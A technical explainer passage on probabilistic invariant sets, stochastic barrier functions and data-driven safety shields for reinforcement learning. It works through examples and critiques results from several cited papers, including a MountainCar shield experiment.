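This leads to a simple method for continuous states: compute a robust control-invariant set and add every state from which one action reaches it with probability at least $p$. The resulting set may not be the largest possible. For finite systems, Gao and colleagues compute the infinite-horizon probabilities exactly with a mixed-integer linear program, which can be slow for large systems. They tested this on a simulated robot with 64 states, each combining a cell on a four-by-four grid with a heading. A command to drive forward worked only 80% of the time, but there was one cell where the robot could stay safe indefinitely. In two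 passes, their method found a set that is invariant with probability 0.9.

### What unbounded noise does

Normally distributed noise has no upper bound, so in a bounded set it eventually defeats every controller. Suppose the next state is $g(x, u) + w$, where $w$ is normally distributed with the same variance at every step, and $Q$ has width $D$ in some direction in which the noise acts. Whatever value of $g(x, u)$ the controller aims for, the next state is in $Q$ with probability at most

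$$q = P(|w_1| \le D/2) < 1,$$

where $w_1$ is the noise in that direction. The controller does best by aiming for the middle. The probability of staying for $N$ steps is therefore at most $q^N$, which approaches zero even if the controller has unlimited force. $Q$ therefore has no invariant core.

Gao and colleagues give an example in which a controller must keep a room between 23 and 28 °C. Each step lasts one minute, and the temperature follows

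$$x' = 0.9x + u + 1.5 + w, \qquad |u| \le 2,$$

with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 °C. They calculated that from every temperature in the range, the controller can keep the room within it for 50 minutes with probability at least 98%. At 23 °C, the next step carries a risk of about 0.8% even with full heating. In the middle of the range, the risk per step is about $6 \times 10^{-7}$. This is also the lowest risk that any controller can achieve, so the average time until the temperature leaves the range is at most about 3.3 years. The infinite-horizon probability is zero, which matters little to anyone who wants a comfortable room for an afternoon.

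Whether the constraint set is bounded matters here. If $x' = x + 1 + w$ and the constraint is the unbounded set $x \ge 0$, the state drifts away from the boundary and may never cross it.

A designer can recover a positive infinite-horizon probability by assuming the noise is bounded, but the guarantee may then depend mostly on that assumption. In another example, Gao and colleagues use noise with a standard deviation of 1/30 in each of two coordinates and cut it off at 0.05. Without the cut-off, about a quarter of draws would exceed this limit in at least one coordinate.

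Sets defined separately for each time avoid the problem because they allow the system to leave and return. *Probabilistic Reachable Set Estimation for Saturated Systems with Unbounded Additive Disturbances* (2025) constructs such sets for linear systems, even when the noise is unbounded and the control is limited.

Small model errors also matter more over an infinite horizon. If an action keeps the system in place with probability 1 and the model uses 0.999999, the one-step error is one millionth. But the probability of staying in place forever under that action is 1 in the true system and 0 in the model. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) explains that this is why one-step error bounds do not generally extend to infinite horizons.

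Over $N$ steps, Gao and colleagues bound the error from replacing continuous states and actions with a grid by

$$4NL\,|Q|\,s,$$

where $s$ is the grid spacing, $|Q|$ is the volume of the set and $L$ limits how fast the transition density changes. For the room and 50 steps, an error of at most 0.01 would need a spacing of about 0.00001 °C, or roughly half a million temperatures. In the two-coordinate example, they ignore this error because they consider $L$ small, but for that noise $L$ is more than 2,600. The finite-horizon sets they plot for it are therefore estimates without a guarantee.

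### Barrier functions for random systems

A barrier function can bound the probability of staying without the full recursion. The earlier condition limited how fast the margin $-B(x)$ may shrink at each step. For a random system, the designer can limit its average instead:

$$\mathbb{E}[B(x')] \le (1-\alpha)B(x).$$

Suppose some action satisfies this at every state with $B(x) \le 0$, and let $c$ be the largest margin in the set. If failed runs count as having zero margin, the average margin after $N$ steps is at least $(1-\alpha)^N$ times the initial one. No run has a margin above $c$, so the share of runs still in the set cannot be too small:

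$$P(\text{stay for } N \text{ steps}) \ge \frac{-B(x_0)}{c}(1-\alpha)^N.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0.1$ guarantees safety forever in a deterministic system, but in a stochastic system that starts with half the largest margin, it guarantees only a 17% probability of staying safe for ten steps. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also certifies safety over finite horizons, because a system under unbounded noise eventually leaves the safe set.

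With $\alpha = 0$, the average margin never falls, and the bound holds forever. In the two-state example, suppose state 2 has a margin of 1, state 1 a margin of 0.9 and failure a margin of 0. Action $b$ then preserves the average margin, and the bound from state 1 is $0.9/1$, which equals the exact probability. The infinite-horizon probability is the best possible margin. If the set is bounded and normally distributed noise acts at every step, the state is certain to leave eventually, so no useful margin can satisfy the condition with $\alpha = 0$.

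*Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) studies the continuous-time versions. If the expected margin falls at a rate of at most $k$ times its current value, the argument above gives a probability of at least $(-B(x_0)/c)\,e^{-kT}$ of staying in the set for a time $T$. The paper has $e^{-cT}$ instead of $e^{-kT}$, which cannot be right in general, because $c$ depends on the unit used to measure the margin and the probability does not.

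In continuous time, a controller with unlimited force can keep a noisy system in a bounded set with probability 1, because the noise moves the state continuously and the controller can react before the state reaches the boundary. But the force may have to grow without limit as the state nears the boundary. In a one-dimensional example by Wang and colleagues, it grows in inverse proportion to the remaining distance.

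In simulations of a car following a slower one, they compared this approach with a barrier that only keeps the average margin from falling. With unlimited control, 90% of runs were safe under the first method and 70% under the second. With limited braking, the first method's share fell to 25% and the second's to 65%. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, but the large drop for the first method fits the theory. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions with Bayesian Inference for Unknown Stochastic Differential Equations* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends the second method to systems whose dynamics and noise the designer must estimate from data.

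### Finding the sets from data

The recursion requires the transition probabilities, which a reinforcement learner usually does not know. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, estimate the sets from observed transitions. (Their $\epsilon$ is the tolerated probability of failure, whereas for Gao and colleagues $\epsilon$ is the probability of staying.)

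They assume a finite set of actions and a linear MDP, in which each transition probability is a weighted sum of $d$ known features:

$$P(x' \in A \mid x, u) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(x, u)\,\nu_i(A).$$

The designer knows the features $\phi_i$ but not the weights $\nu_i(A)$. The dynamics themselves need not be linear. Under this assumption, the expected value of any bounded function of the next state is also linear in the features. A program can therefore use linear regression to estimate the unknown part of the recursion, the expected value of $V_k(x')$.

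An estimate that is too high could make an unsafe state look safe. The method therefore replaces each estimate with a lower bound:

$$\hat\theta_k \cdot \phi(x,u) - \beta_k \sqrt{\phi(x,u)^\top M_k^{-1} \phi(x,u)}, \qquad M_k = I + \sum_t \phi_t \phi_t^\top.$$

Here $\hat\theta_k$ contains the regression coefficients and $\phi_t$ the features of the $t$-th observed state and action. The square root is large where the data contain little information about a state and action, and $\beta_k$ sets the confidence level. If all the lower bounds hold, the program never overestimates the probability of staying, so one pass of the exact calculation would also keep every state that the program keeps. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this happens with confidence at least $\eta$ if the failure probabilities of the individual bounds add up to at most $1 - \eta$. Each of the $N$ stages needs its own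 independent data.

The theorem does not specify how many samples are needed. Suppose there are 100 state-action pairs, each with its own feature, so $d = 100$. After $n$ observations of a pair, the square root equals $1/\sqrt{n+1}$. Under its assumptions, the standard confidence bound that the paper cites makes $\beta_k$ at least $\sqrt{d} = 10$. Reducing the deduction to 0.01 therefore takes about a million observations of that pair. A bound designed for separate pairs would need far fewer. A state whose true probability only just meets the requirement may fail the test even with a lot of data.

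The theorem also applies only to a set chosen in advance. A program that searches for a set and checks it on the same data may select one that looks safe by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore build a candidate from one dataset and test it on another. An unsuitable candidate passes with probability at most $1 - \eta$. Each new candidate requires fresh test data.

The learner can then use the set in a safety filter, which Hashimoto and colleagues call a shield. The designer must supply an initial set that is already safe with high probability in one step. Collecting the test data may also be risky, because the policy that collects them must not depend on the current shield or anything else learned from the first dataset, so it cannot benefit from the shield's latest improvements.

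Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a modified version of MountainCar, a standard task in which a weak car must build up momentum to climb out of a valley. The car had to keep its position and speed within fixed limits. They trained two common RL algorithms, DQN and SARSA, with 30 random seeds each:

| Algorithm | Runs without any violation | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
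| DQN with shield | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA with shield | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The shield clearly prevented violations in this task. It may also have made the goal harder to reach for SARSA. Hashimoto and colleagues attribute this to restrictions near the edge of the set, where the car needs to move fast. All 30 runs were safe, but this is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10% at 95% confidence.

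However, the experiment does not test the probabilistic guarantee. The car's motion is deterministic, so the probability of landing in a given set is either 0 or 1 and jumps between them as the starting state changes. The theory requires features that vary continuously with the state, and a weighted sum of such features cannot reproduce these jumps. Hashimoto and colleagues also tuned the size of the deduction by hand instead of deriving it from the required confidence. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.
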